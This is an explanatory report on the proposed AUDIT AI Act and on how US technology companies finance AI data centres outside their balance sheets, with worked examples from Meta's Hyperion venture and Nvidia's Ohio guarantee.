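# The AUDIT AI Act and the disclosure of AI financing in the United States

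## What the bill proposes and the disclosure system it would change

The AUDIT AI Act is a United States Senate bill on how public companies report their spending on artificial intelligence, the debts and contracts that finance it, and the related risks. Its full name is the Advancing Uniform Disclosure of Investments and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence Act. Two Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland, and two Republicans, John Kennedy of Louisiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, introduced it on 19 November 2026. The bill would leave much of the detail to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that sets and enforces disclosure rules for public companies.

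All four sponsors sit on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles legislation on the SEC. Warner's office announced the bill in a press release, which Targeted News Service distributed the same day under a headline about more "transparency and oversight of AI investments". The draft that the sponsors released had no bill number, according to the journalist Faisal (2026) in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*. This is common, since senators' offices often publish a new bill before the Senate's clerks have numbered it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The day after the bill was introduced, Senate Democrats were already debating AI legislation for the next Congress, as the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), so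 the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The bill has five main provisions, which IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) sets out most fully:

- **Financing.** Companies would identify the entities and arrangements through which they pay for AI infrastructure, such as joint ventures, leases and guarantees.
- **Governance.** Companies would state whether they have an AI governance policy and a board committee that oversees AI, and explain themselves if they do not.
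- **Risk.** Companies with significant AI exposure would add a standard section on AI risks to their annual report.
- **Accounting study.** The SEC would examine whether financial reporting adequately captures AI research, infrastructure and revenue.
- **Automated trading.** The SEC would report every year on how automated investment strategies affect securities prices and market efficiency.

The first three provisions would put new duties on companies, but only after the SEC wrote rules, for which Faisal gives a deadline of 180 days. The SEC alone would produce the accounting study and the trading report, and neither would require companies to change their filings.

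### The SEC and the filings

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929, and gave it two statutes to administer. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs what companies must keep reporting once investors trade their securities. Both laws work mainly by requiring disclosure. The SEC does not judge whether an investment is wise or a company is borrowing too much, and a company may sell shares in a very risky business as long as it describes the risks truthfully. The AUDIT AI Act takes the same approach, and none of its reported provisions would cap a company's AI spending or forbid any way of paying for it.

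A company's main disclosure document is the annual report on Form 10-K. Its opening part describes the business, the chief risks, the company's properties and any important lawsuits. In the next section, management's discussion and analysis, executives explain the year's results, where the company's cash comes from and what it has promised to pay. The audited financial statements follow, made up of the balance sheet, the income statement, the cash flow statement and the notes. The notes matter for AI financing because they may be the only part of the statements where a promise that accounting rules keep off the balance sheet appears. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the report.

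Form 10-Q is a shorter report that a company files after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. It updates the annual report, and its financial statements are unaudited. If a company signs several large data-centre contracts in a year, investors may learn about some of them most of a year later from annual reports than from quarterly ones. The financing provision covers both forms, but IANS describes the AI risk section as applying only to the 10-K.

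Offering documents are the third kind of filing that the financing provision covers. A company that sells securities to the public files a registration statement, which consists mostly of the prospectus that buyers receive. An established company can use a short form that incorporates its latest 10-K and 10-Qs by reference, so any new disclosure in those reports would automatically become part of its offering documents. A mistake would then carry more legal risk, because the 1933 Act lets investors who bought in a registered offering sue the company over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. IANS and Faisal both use the term "offering statements", which SEC rules reserve for a type of small exempt offering. The sponsors presumably mean registration statements too, since a company with a large AI building programme would be unlikely to use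 the small-offering route.

### What "material" means

Much of this disclosure system depends on whether information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would be likely to weigh it in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. The Supreme Court settled the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), where it asked whether a fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information that investors already had. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how probable the event is and how large it would be for the company.

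Suppose a company promises the owners of a data centre that it will cover up to $10 billion of any fall in the building's value by 2030, and estimates a 5% chance of paying the full amount. Ignoring smaller payouts, the expected cost is $500 million. That is 0.5% of annual profit for a company earning $100 billion a year, but 25% for one earning $2 billion, which would need five years of profit to cover the full payment. The same contract could therefore be immaterial for the first company and plainly material for the second. Accountants have long used 5% of profit as a rough starting point for judging materiality, but SEC staff warned in 1999 that a company may not rely on a percentage alone, because a small sum can still matter if, for example, it hides a change in a trend.

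The larger a company is, the bigger the deal it can reasonably treat as immaterial, and the companies that build the most for AI are among the largest in the world. Their judgement may be correct for their own shareholders, but an outsider trying to add up the whole industry's AI commitments will find that some never appear by name.

Companies also have no general duty to publish every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, even where another SEC rule called for the information. An omission violates that rule only when it makes something the company did say misleading. A duty to disclose therefore has to come from a specific requirement, and the AUDIT AI Act is meant to create such requirements.

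Most SEC disclosure rules use the materiality test, but a few replace it with a fixed threshold. For example, companies must report certain environmental proceedings involving a government agency when they expect penalties above a stated dollar amount, regardless of the company's wealth. It is still unclear which approach the bill takes. Faisal refers to "major" debt arrangements and IANS to "relevant" AI entities, and neither word has a settled legal meaning. If the final text adds the word "material", large companies will keep much of the discretion they have now.

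The SEC's present leadership would probably want it added. Gibson Dunn's *Considerations for Preparing Your 2025 Form 10-K* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as stressing continuity in the core disclosure framework and "materiality-driven reporting". Some advocates of more AI disclosure also start from materiality. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC issue guidance on which AI matters are material and add a standing 10-K section on AI strategy, governance, risk and dependencies. Parts of that section would overlap with the AUDIT AI Act's requirements. The paper also proposes that companies report AI incidents as they happen, which neither IANS nor Faisal mentions in describing the bill.

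### Who sets which rules

Three bodies decide what goes into a 10-K. Congress passes statutes, in which it can order the SEC to regulate a subject and set how much discretion the SEC has in doing so. The SEC then writes rules, which have the force of law as long as they stay within the statute. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit organisation, writes the accounting standards that determine what counts as an asset, a debt or a profit. The SEC has the legal power to set those standards itself, but it has relied on the FASB for decades.

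Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease on a data centre that a developer will finish in two years. Under the FASB's standard, the lease becomes a liability on the balance sheet when the developer hands the building over. Until then it is an uncommenced lease, which the company describes in a note if the obligations are significant. SEC rules separately require management's discussion to cover material cash requirements, including those from known contracts, so the lease may also appear there, perhaps combined with many others in a total. Congress has so far set no rules specifically for data-centre leases.

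Under the AUDIT AI Act, Congress would direct the SEC to write a rule requiring information about AI financing, and companies would have to identify arrangements like this lease in their filings. The FASB's standard would stay as it is, so the lease would remain off the balance sheet for the same two years and the company's reported debt would not change. Readers of the filings could, however, learn more about the lease during that time. The study of AI accounting is the only part of the bill that deals with the FASB's responsibilities, and it could not amend the standard.

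### Which companies the bill would cover

IANS and Faisal both describe the financing provision as applying to "non-financial public companies". Public companies here are those that must file reports with the SEC, usually because their shares trade on an American exchange. "Non-financial" excludes banks, insurers and similar firms, although many of them also file 10-Ks. The provision would therefore cover the companies that commission, lease or supply data centres, but not most of those that lend the money.

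Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier, complementary bill, the AI Bubble Transparency Act, in June 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). It would have the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that studies risks to the financial system, collect data from financial companies on their AI-related exposures.

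Neither IANS nor Faisal reports how the AUDIT AI Act distinguishes financial from non-financial companies. One possible test comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, which for some purposes treats a company as financial if at least 85% of its revenue or assets comes from financial activities. Under that test, a chipmaker that lends to its customers as a sideline would be non-financial, so the provision would cover it. The classification is less clear for a property trust that owns and rents out data centres. The exclusion of financial companies may not apply to the whole bill, since both accounts use "non-financial" only for the financing provision and describe the governance and risk provisions in other terms.

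Neither account mentions a minimum company size. The only filter they describe is "significant AI exposure", which determines which companies must write the risk section. The SEC already sorts companies by size through filer status, which sets a company's deadlines and, in some cases, how much it must disclose, according to a 2025 guide to the 10-K by the law firm DLA Piper. The top class started at $700 million of public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Unless the statute ruled it out, the SEC could use such classes to exempt small companies, which are already allowed to omit the ordinary risk section from their 10-Ks.

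Foreign companies are a more likely gap in the bill's coverage. A company based abroad with shares listed in New York can often qualify as a foreign private issuer, which has lighter reporting duties. White & Case's *Key considerations for the 2026 annual reporting and proxy season* (2026) notes that these issuers file their annual report on Form 20-F. They do not have to file 10-Qs. Alibaba, the Chinese cloud and shopping company, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, both report this way. A requirement to add a risk section to "Form 10-K" would not cover either company unless the bill or the SEC extended it to Form 20-F.

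Private companies are exempt from the periodic filings. A company can grow very large without reporting to the SEC if it does not list its shares, sell securities in a registered offering or acquire too many shareholders. In 2012 the JOBS Act raised the shareholder limit from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or financial expertise, and stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse the changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting. The AUDIT AI Act, as reported, would not do so. It would affect a private AI developer only when a public company had to name that developer as a partner, customer or borrower. A developer that lists its shares comes under the rules directly, as Anthropic did with a record share offering around the time the bill was introduced.

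The greatest uncertainty is what the bill covers, because neither account quotes a definition of AI or of AI infrastructure. Congress could use the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That definition is broad enough to include a bank's credit-scoring software, but it does little to settle which buildings count as AI infrastructure. An order that Joe Biden signed in January 2025 included the power plants and transmission lines that serve AI data centres. Donald Trump revoked it that July, and his replacement order, on building permits, defined a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand dedicated to AI work. A definition like Biden's would cover contracts with energy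 companies, while one like Trump's would exclude smaller sites and require companies to decide how much of a data centre is "dedicated" to AI when it also stores email and streams video.

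## How AI data centres are financed outside company balance sheets

A technology company that needs a data centre can borrow the money, build the centre, and record both the building and the debt on its balance sheet. It can also rent a centre owned by outside investors. Renting gives the company the same computing space, but most of the cost may stay out of its reported debt for years. Property developers have long built offices and warehouses for tenants who signed leases in advance, but the sums involved in AI are far larger, and the financing provision of the AUDIT AI Act is largely a response to them.

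### From site to lease

A joint deal between a technology company and outside investors usually goes like this:

1. The company picks a site, secures electricity for it and often starts building with its own money.
2. The company and an investment firm form a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity set up to own the data centre and borrow against it. The company hands over the land and any unfinished buildings, and the investment firm puts in cash. If both own a share, the SPV is also a joint venture.
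3. The SPV sells bonds to insurers, funds and other lenders. Sometimes the investment firm borrows instead, through another entity that holds its share.
4. The SPV pays for construction, which the technology company may manage.
5. The company moves in when the building is ready, under a lease that it signed at the start. Its rent provides the money to repay the bondholders.
6. When the lease runs out, the company renews it or leaves. If it has guaranteed the building's value, leaving may cost it a further payment.

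If the campus costs $10 billion and the company borrows the whole sum itself, its debt rises by $10 billion. If it instead takes a 20% stake in an SPV and investors supply the rest, it records a $2 billion investment and little else until the lease begins.

The special-purpose vehicle (SPV) has no other business, so its lenders care mostly about the tenant. A long lease with a rich company, or a short one with a guarantee attached, lets the SPV borrow on better terms than a developer could get alone. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined these arrangements in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Fed found that the arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects without an immediate, direct effect on their own balance sheets.

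Many data centres are built without a joint venture. A developer finds a tenant, borrows against the signed lease and builds the facility. The tenant owns no part of the developer's SPV and accounts only for the lease.

### When the SPV's debts count as the company's own

A company normally consolidates another entity (includes its assets and debts in the company's own accounts) if it owns most of the voting shares. But votes are a poor guide to who controls an SPV, because the parties' initial contracts determine most of what it will do. Accounting standards therefore treat many SPVs as variable interest entities (VIEs). An SPV is a VIE if, for example, its owners have put in too little money for it to operate without further support, or if they lack the usual powers and risks of owners.

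A company must consolidate a VIE if both of these things are true:

- It has the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the VIE's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or has a right to benefits, that could be significant to the VIE.

A company that meets only one of the two conditions keeps the VIE out of its accounts. It can therefore bear most of a data centre's risk without recording the debt, if another party makes the most important decisions.

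The test used to put more weight on risk. The FASB created the VIE rules in 2003, after the energy company Enron collapsed with large debts hidden in off-balance-sheet partnerships. At first, a party that stood to absorb most of a VIE's expected losses generally had to consolidate it. In the 2008 financial crisis, banks had to rescue vehicles that they had left off their books under that rule. The FASB then made power over the VIE a separate requirement for consolidation, starting in 2010. The change forced banks to consolidate many of the vehicles they ran, but it can help a tenant avoid consolidation if the tenant guarantees a building's value without controlling its resale.

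Deciding which activities matter most takes judgement, and the answer depends partly on the length of the lease. If a tenant has signed for 20 years at a fixed rent, the owner has few decisions left that could change the building's returns. If the tenant can leave after four years, those returns depend heavily on how well the owner finds a replacement. A short lease therefore helps a company argue that re-letting is the activity that matters most and that the owner controls it.

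### Why signed contracts are not yet liabilities

In accounting, a liability is a present obligation, and signing a contract usually does not create one. The company owes nothing for the goods or space until the other side delivers them.

A lease that has not commenced appears only in the notes until the owner hands over the building. The tenant then records a liability equal to the present value of the rent, which is the total of the future payments, each discounted for the time until it is due. It also records an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. A tenant that controls the building during construction, for example because it owns the unfinished structure, must record the work as its own before the handover, so it matters that the SPV holds the land and buildings from the start.

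Once the lease begins, its length determines the size of the liability. The tenant counts an optional renewal only if it is reasonably certain to renew. A company that signs for four years and may stay for 20 can therefore record four years of rent, unless it has a compelling economic reason to stay.

Purchase commitments work in a similar way. If a company orders $5 billion of chips for delivery over two years, it records a liability as each batch arrives. Many contracts for cloud capacity and energy are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer must pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. These commitments also stay off the balance sheet until the supplier makes the capacity available. A company must sometimes recognise a loss early, such as when it has agreed a fixed price for inventory that has since become much cheaper.

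A tenant that gives a residual value guarantee promises to make up a shortfall in its building's value, but it adds to its lease liability only the amount it will probably owe. Accountants commonly read "probable" as a chance of about 70% or more. A tenant that sees a 40% chance of having to pay $10 billion therefore records nothing, although its expected cost is $4 billion. If the chance rises to 80%, it adds the $10 billion to its liability. The tenant must revisit its estimate during the lease, so a large debt can appear suddenly. This would probably happen at a bad time, since a fall in demand for data centres would make such payments more likely for many tenants at once.

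A stricter rule applies to guarantees of another company's debts, such as those some chipmakers give for their customers. The guarantor generally has to record the guarantee's fair value, roughly what an unrelated company would charge to take on the same risk, even if it never expects to pay.

Under these rules, very large commitments can appear only in the notes to a company's accounts. In its report for the quarter ending 31 March 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, recorded $58.75 billion of long-term bonds as debt. It had also signed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Some will start as late as 2036, and some last 30 years. It had another $237.67 billion of contracts that it could not cancel, mostly for servers, network equipment, data centres and other companies' cloud capacity, but also for consumer devices. About $42 billion of that was due in 2026 and $48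 billion in 2027. In April, Meta signed roughly $24 billion of further contracts. It reports the leases and the contracts as two totals and does not list the landlords or suppliers.

The totals combine firm promises with looser ones, and they leave out some obligations. Meta may also have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but less if the provider can sell the capacity to other customers. Under a different purchase agreement, Meta has had to put $5 billion in escrow, which it cannot spend on anything else until it has met its obligations.

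### Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana

In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners agreed to cover development costs of about $27 billion in those proportions. The money pays for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network systems. The announcement does not list servers, so Meta will presumably buy them separately.

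Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings to the venture, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion in cash when the deal closed. If the $7 billion bought 80% of the venture, the venture was worth about $8.75 billion after that payment, and Meta's 20% share was worth $1.75 billion. Meta would then have contributed assets worth about $4.75 billion and received $3 billion back. This is consistent with Meta's later valuation of its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025.

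Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling debt to PIMCO, a large bond manager, and other investors. The sale was private, so it did not require the kind of registration statement that the AUDIT AI Act would cover. The bonds last about 24 years, until 2049, but Meta has made a firm commitment to only the first four years of its leases, which begin in 2029. It has options to extend them to 20 years in all, until 2049. At about $3.1 billion a year, rent for the first term totals $12.31 billion, less than half of the development cost, so the bondholders depend on Meta either renewing its leases or paying under its guarantee.

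The four-year term makes a large difference to what Meta will record in 2029. Assuming equal annual payments and a 5% interest rate, the rent has a present value of about $10.9 billion over the first term, compared with about $38 billion over twenty years. Meta will have to use a longer period if, when the leases begin, it is reasonably certain to renew them. That may be hard to deny if it has just filled the campus with expensive servers. But AI hardware has a useful life of only four to six years, which has pushed companies towards shorter leases with guarantees, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Meta could plausibly wait to see what its next generation of machines requires before deciding whether to renew.

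Meta treats the venture as a VIE and does not consolidate it, because it concluded that it lacks power over the activities that most affect the venture's performance. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property, but it judges that performance depends most on remarketing the campus, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual buildings. Meta does not control those decisions. Without that control, its exposure to loss, which it puts at a maximum of $45.99 billion, does not require consolidation. Consolidation would have added the campus to Meta's balance sheet, along with the outside investors' claims on it. Blue Owl's share of the budget alone equals 37% of Meta's long-term debt.

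There is a reasonable case for Meta's conclusion, because Meta can leave after four years and the owners' main uncertainty is therefore what the campus will be worth to somebody else. But remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, which is Meta's decision. As long as it stays, the way it builds and runs the site may affect the results more than remarketing does. The guarantee also means that Meta would bear much of the cost if the owners remarketed the campus badly. Meta acknowledges that the assessment required significant judgement, and another company might decide differently on similar facts.

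### What Meta would owe if it left Hyperion

Meta has guaranteed the value of the campus for the first 16 years of operations. The guarantee has a total threshold of about $28 billion, which declines over time. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions hold, the most it can owe is:

payment = threshold − fair value of the property at that time

Meta owes nothing if the property is worth more than the threshold. The table assumes that Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, after the first four years. Meta's quarterly report does not include a schedule for the threshold's decline, so the table shows one case in which the threshold has not fallen and another in which it has fallen to $22 billion.

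| Value of the campus in 2033 | Owed with a $28 billion threshold | Owed with a $22 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion |
| Nothing | $28 billion | $22 billion |

Meta would have paid about $12.3 billion in rent by then. If the campus was worth $10 billion and the threshold had not fallen, Meta's four years at Hyperion would have cost it up to $30.3 billion, more than the budget for building the campus. Meta would also have lost money on its 20% stake.

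Meta calculates the shortfall for each property separately. If it left two buildings with thresholds of $7 billion each, and they were worth $9 billion and $4 billion, it could owe $3 billion, because the surplus on the first would not offset the shortfall on the second.

Meta puts its maximum loss at $45.99 billion. This includes $2.37 billion for its existing stake, $12.31 billion of rent, about $28 billion under the guarantee and, by subtraction, about $3.3 billion that it still has to put into construction. Meta would lose all of this only if the campus became worthless, which is unlikely for a site with new buildings and a large power supply.

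Meta does not consider a payment under the guarantee probable, so it has recorded no liability. A payment would fall due only if Meta left and the property was worth less than the threshold. If each event had a 50% chance and they were unrelated, the chance of a payment would be only 25%. But they are probably related, because a slump in demand for AI would give Meta a reason to leave and would also reduce what other tenants or buyers would offer for the campus.

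### Adding up the whole industry's commitments

Estimates of the total for the largest companies range from $662 billion to more than $3 trillion. Shaping Tomorrow reports that Moody's, a credit-rating agency, counted only data-centre leases and found $969 billion of them at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion had not begun. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei also counted orders for chips and servers, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. The Fed counted guarantees as well, and included two chip companies, Nvidia and Broadcom.

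| Estimate | Companies | Total off the balance sheet | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, end of 2025 | The five largest US cloud companies | $662 billion | Data-centre leases that had not begun |
| Nikkei, July 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $1.65 trillion | Long-term commitments, largely for data-centre leases, chips and servers |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Nikkei's five, Broadcom and Nvidia | More than $3 trillion | More than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees |

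The Wall Street Journal also arrived at about $3 trillion, in August 2026, but for nine companies.

The Fed published only totals for the group. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) tried to reconstruct them from the seven companies' filings for dates around 30 June 2026. It arrived at $3.18 trillion, made up of $1.14 trillion of leases that had not yet started, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts and $115 billion of guarantees. Guarantees were only about 4% of the total, though one that Nvidia signed in August, with a cap of $105 billion, would nearly double them. Most of the $3 trillion is rent and orders for things the companies expect to use themselves.

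The extra companies do not seem to explain why the Fed's figure is almost twice Nikkei's. Nvidia's $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts accounts for less than a fifth of the gap between Nikkei's total and the reconstructed one. Unless Broadcom's contracts are very large, most of the rest must come from newer filings or from contracts that Nikkei left out. Some of the difference may have little to do with AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, and the content presumably includes programming for YouTube.

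Comparisons with debt vary even more. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares Nikkei's total with the $1.35 trillion of debt that the five companies report. But Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the debt of all seven companies in the Fed's group to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. Nikkei almost certainly defines debt more broadly, and may include leases already on the balance sheet and other liabilities. Off-balance-sheet commitments are about 1.2 times debt on Nikkei's figures and almost four times debt on the Fed's.

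These ratios are only a rough guide, because commitments differ from debt. A borrower has already received the money it must repay, while a company with a future lease or a chip order will get something for each payment and may be able to sublet the building or resell the capacity. The totals also don't discount future payments. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $15 billion to the Fed's count, but its present value at an interest rate of 5% is about $10.4 billion. The Fed counts guarantees at the most the company could owe. It warns that its figures are "not directly comparable" with debt, and Barr described the total as a "potential maximum nominal value".

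A take-or-pay contract can still burden a company much as a loan does, because the company has to pay on schedule even if too few customers want its AI services, and it cannot simply cancel. Moody's found that the $662 billion of uncommenced leases was 13% larger than the five companies' adjusted debt, a measure that rating agencies use to count different kinds of borrowing on the same basis. In a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, the Fed concludes that large technology companies' exposure to a downturn could be substantially greater than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. The companies have promised to pay more than their reported debt, but they owe less than $3 trillion.

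### The companies' case

These structures are legal, and companies disclose them. Nikkei based its total on published financial statements, so Stanciuc's word "hiding" goes too far. Stanciuc also compares the structures to Enron's, but quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who told Bloomberg Law that Enron's crime was hiding its vehicles, not having them. Meta describes its Louisiana venture, its guarantee and its maximum loss in its quarterly report. It gives far less detail about its other leases, and Hyperion's first-term rent equals less than 7% of the total for leases that have not yet begun.

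Outside money also allows companies to build faster. The largest cloud companies have paid for much of their expansion from profits. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed report, notes that strong cash flows had reduced their need to issue debt, at least until this year. When Meta announced Hyperion, it said the partnership would support the speed and flexibility its data-centre projects need. In March 2026 it approved a similar plan elsewhere, to transfer $1.48 billion of land and unfinished data centres to another party for joint development.

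Flexibility is valuable because nobody knows how much computing AI will need in ten years, or what sort of building the chips will require. A tenant with a four-year lease can move out when the term ends, while a company that owns a campus it no longer wants has to find a buyer.

Companies also argue that they share the risk with investors who are willing to take it. At Hyperion, the investors bear less of it than their 80% stake suggests. The guarantee's threshold starts slightly above the development cost, so Meta covers most of any early fall in value. But the investors take some risk as the threshold declines. If it had fallen to $22 billion and the campus was worth $20 billion when Meta left, Meta would pay $2 billion. The venture would then have $22 billion in property and cash after spending $27 billion on construction, though it would also have collected rent. The investors would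 be unprotected after the guarantee ends, around 2045, or if Meta could not pay. In return, they would receive most of the gain if the campus rose in value.

The guarantee also limits the flexibility that Meta gets from the short lease. Meta can probably leave Hyperion for little or nothing while demand for AI is strong, but it would then have little reason to go. Leaving could be very expensive if demand collapses. If Meta left when the campus was worth $10 billion and the threshold had not fallen, it would owe $18 billion, whereas another four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion. Because the threshold declines over time, renewing could also reduce what Meta owed when it eventually left, so it might renew the lease on a campus it no longer needed.

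## Suppliers that finance their customers, and how losses could spread

Meta guaranteed the value of the Hyperion campus, which it will use itself. A young AI company with little credit history cannot offer a convincing guarantee, so some chipmakers now provide one on their customers' behalf. Others buy shares in their customers, which gives the customers money to spend. Critics call both practices circular financing because part of what the supplier provides comes back to it as sales.

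Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion of revenue and, if the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, $7.5 billion of gross profit. Buying the shares does not reduce that profit because the shares are an asset, but the chipmaker would generally have to deduct any overpayment for them from its revenue. Its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion, the cost of making the chips. This is a good sale for the chipmaker if the shares keep their value, but if the shares become worthless, it has in effect given the chips away.

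### Nvidia, OpenAI and the Ohio campus

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed its largest guarantee on 17 August 2026. It supports the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio, which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will rent. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets out the terms, partly from a filing that Nvidia made that day. 李, in *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户*, adds the size of Nvidia's investment and the revenue it expects. The deal works like this:

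1. SB Energy, a developer, builds, owns and runs the campus. Nvidia invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy.
2. OpenAI signs a 20-year lease and pays rent to SB Energy.
3. Nvidia guarantees the value of the completed data centres, up to a total of $105 billion.
4. In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, about half of the site. It has an option on the other 3.75 gigawatts.
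5. Nvidia sells the chips. It estimates that each generation installed at the campus could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) describes Nvidia's guarantee as an agreement to "spend" up to $105 billion, but Nvidia may never have to pay anything. It is mainly lending its credit standing, which will help OpenAI secure the lease (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*). The guarantee covers land, power and buildings, so OpenAI still has to find money for the chips. Nvidia is also a shareholder in OpenAI, so some of that money may come from Nvidia itself.

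In July, Nvidia was reportedly considering a much larger plan, with a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion of financing for chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). The final deal has a lower cap and requires more steps before Nvidia has to pay. OpenAI must first default on a lease or become insolvent. SB Energy must then look for another tenant at the same price and, if it finds none, try to sell. Nvidia owes only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to pay Nvidia back.

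Dina concludes that Nvidia is backing the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI failed while other companies wanted the space, Nvidia would therefore owe little or nothing. This distinction would protect Nvidia much less in a general slump, when SB Energy would struggle to find a tenant or a buyer. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would also be worth very little if OpenAI were insolvent.

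Nvidia has a clear commercial reason to take the risk. 李 reports that Nvidia thinks some leading AI developers need computing power faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so selling the campus one generation of chips would earn it roughly $110 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, more than the full guarantee. But it would earn that money over several years. Only the first 800 megawatts should be running by 2028, and an early default could come before Nvidia has sold most of the chips. Nvidia's exposure should also be smaller at that stage, since the guarantee applies to completed data centres.

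### How much support chipmakers have given

In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's credit guarantees had reached $118 billion by the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The Ohio campus accounts for 89% of that. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports $32 billion of future commitments to neoclouds, smaller companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing capacity. Over the nine months, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies, nearly 12 times what it had spent in the same period of 2025.

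These figures put a rough limit on how much of Nvidia's revenue could be money it had invested in other companies. Nvidia sold $212 billion of products in the last two of those three quarters alone, so even if the companies it invested in had spent all $58.1 billion on its chips, that would be well under 27% of its sales for the nine months. The real share is probably lower still, since Nvidia also invests in firms that finance infrastructure, and Kress wants to help suppliers that need capital. But a modest investment or guarantee can persuade lenders to provide far more than Nvidia does, so more of its sales may depend on its support than its own spending suggests.

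Other companies that sell AI chips have made similar promises. In mid-August, Bloomberg put the residual value guarantees in AI financing at about $70 billion, according to 董's article *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Two days later, Nvidia signed the Ohio deal, whose cap exceeds that total. The guarantors are usually chipmakers, but the $70 billion may include some guarantees from tenants, since 董 cites Meta's as an example.

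Many of these guarantees cover chips instead of buildings. An SPV borrows to buy the chips and leases them to an AI company. If that company stops paying, the chipmaker covers whatever the SPV cannot recover by re-leasing or selling the chips. Broadcom, which specialises in custom chips, has guaranteed a $35 billion debt deal of this kind, in which Apollo, Blackstone and other investors fund chips that Anthropic will lease. Because of the guarantee, the senior debt received an investment-grade rating, which lowers the interest. Bank of America's strategists estimate that Broadcom's financing programme could accumulate $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029.

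S&P, a rating agency, treats Broadcom's support as a contingent debt-like obligation and will include it in the company's adjusted debt. Moody's is mainly concerned about how many such deals have been made in a short time. The research firm CreditSights compares Nvidia's support to selling a put option, a contract that obliges the seller to buy something at a fixed price if the holder wants to sell. The seller has almost no costs in good years but large ones in a crash, when customers default and hardware loses value at the same time.

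In August, Nvidia announced a $500 billion financing partnership with six American investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, partly to reduce the industry's reliance on companies funding purchases of each other's products. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia might support up to 25% of residual value, deciding case by case. Supporting 25% of the full $500 billion would add $125 billion to Nvidia's guarantees. In that case, outside investors would supply the cash, but Nvidia would keep a substantial part of the risk.

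### One failure, three losses

When a customer fails, a chip supplier loses future sales. If the supplier has also invested in the customer and guaranteed its data centre, it could lose its investment and have to pay out on the guarantee.

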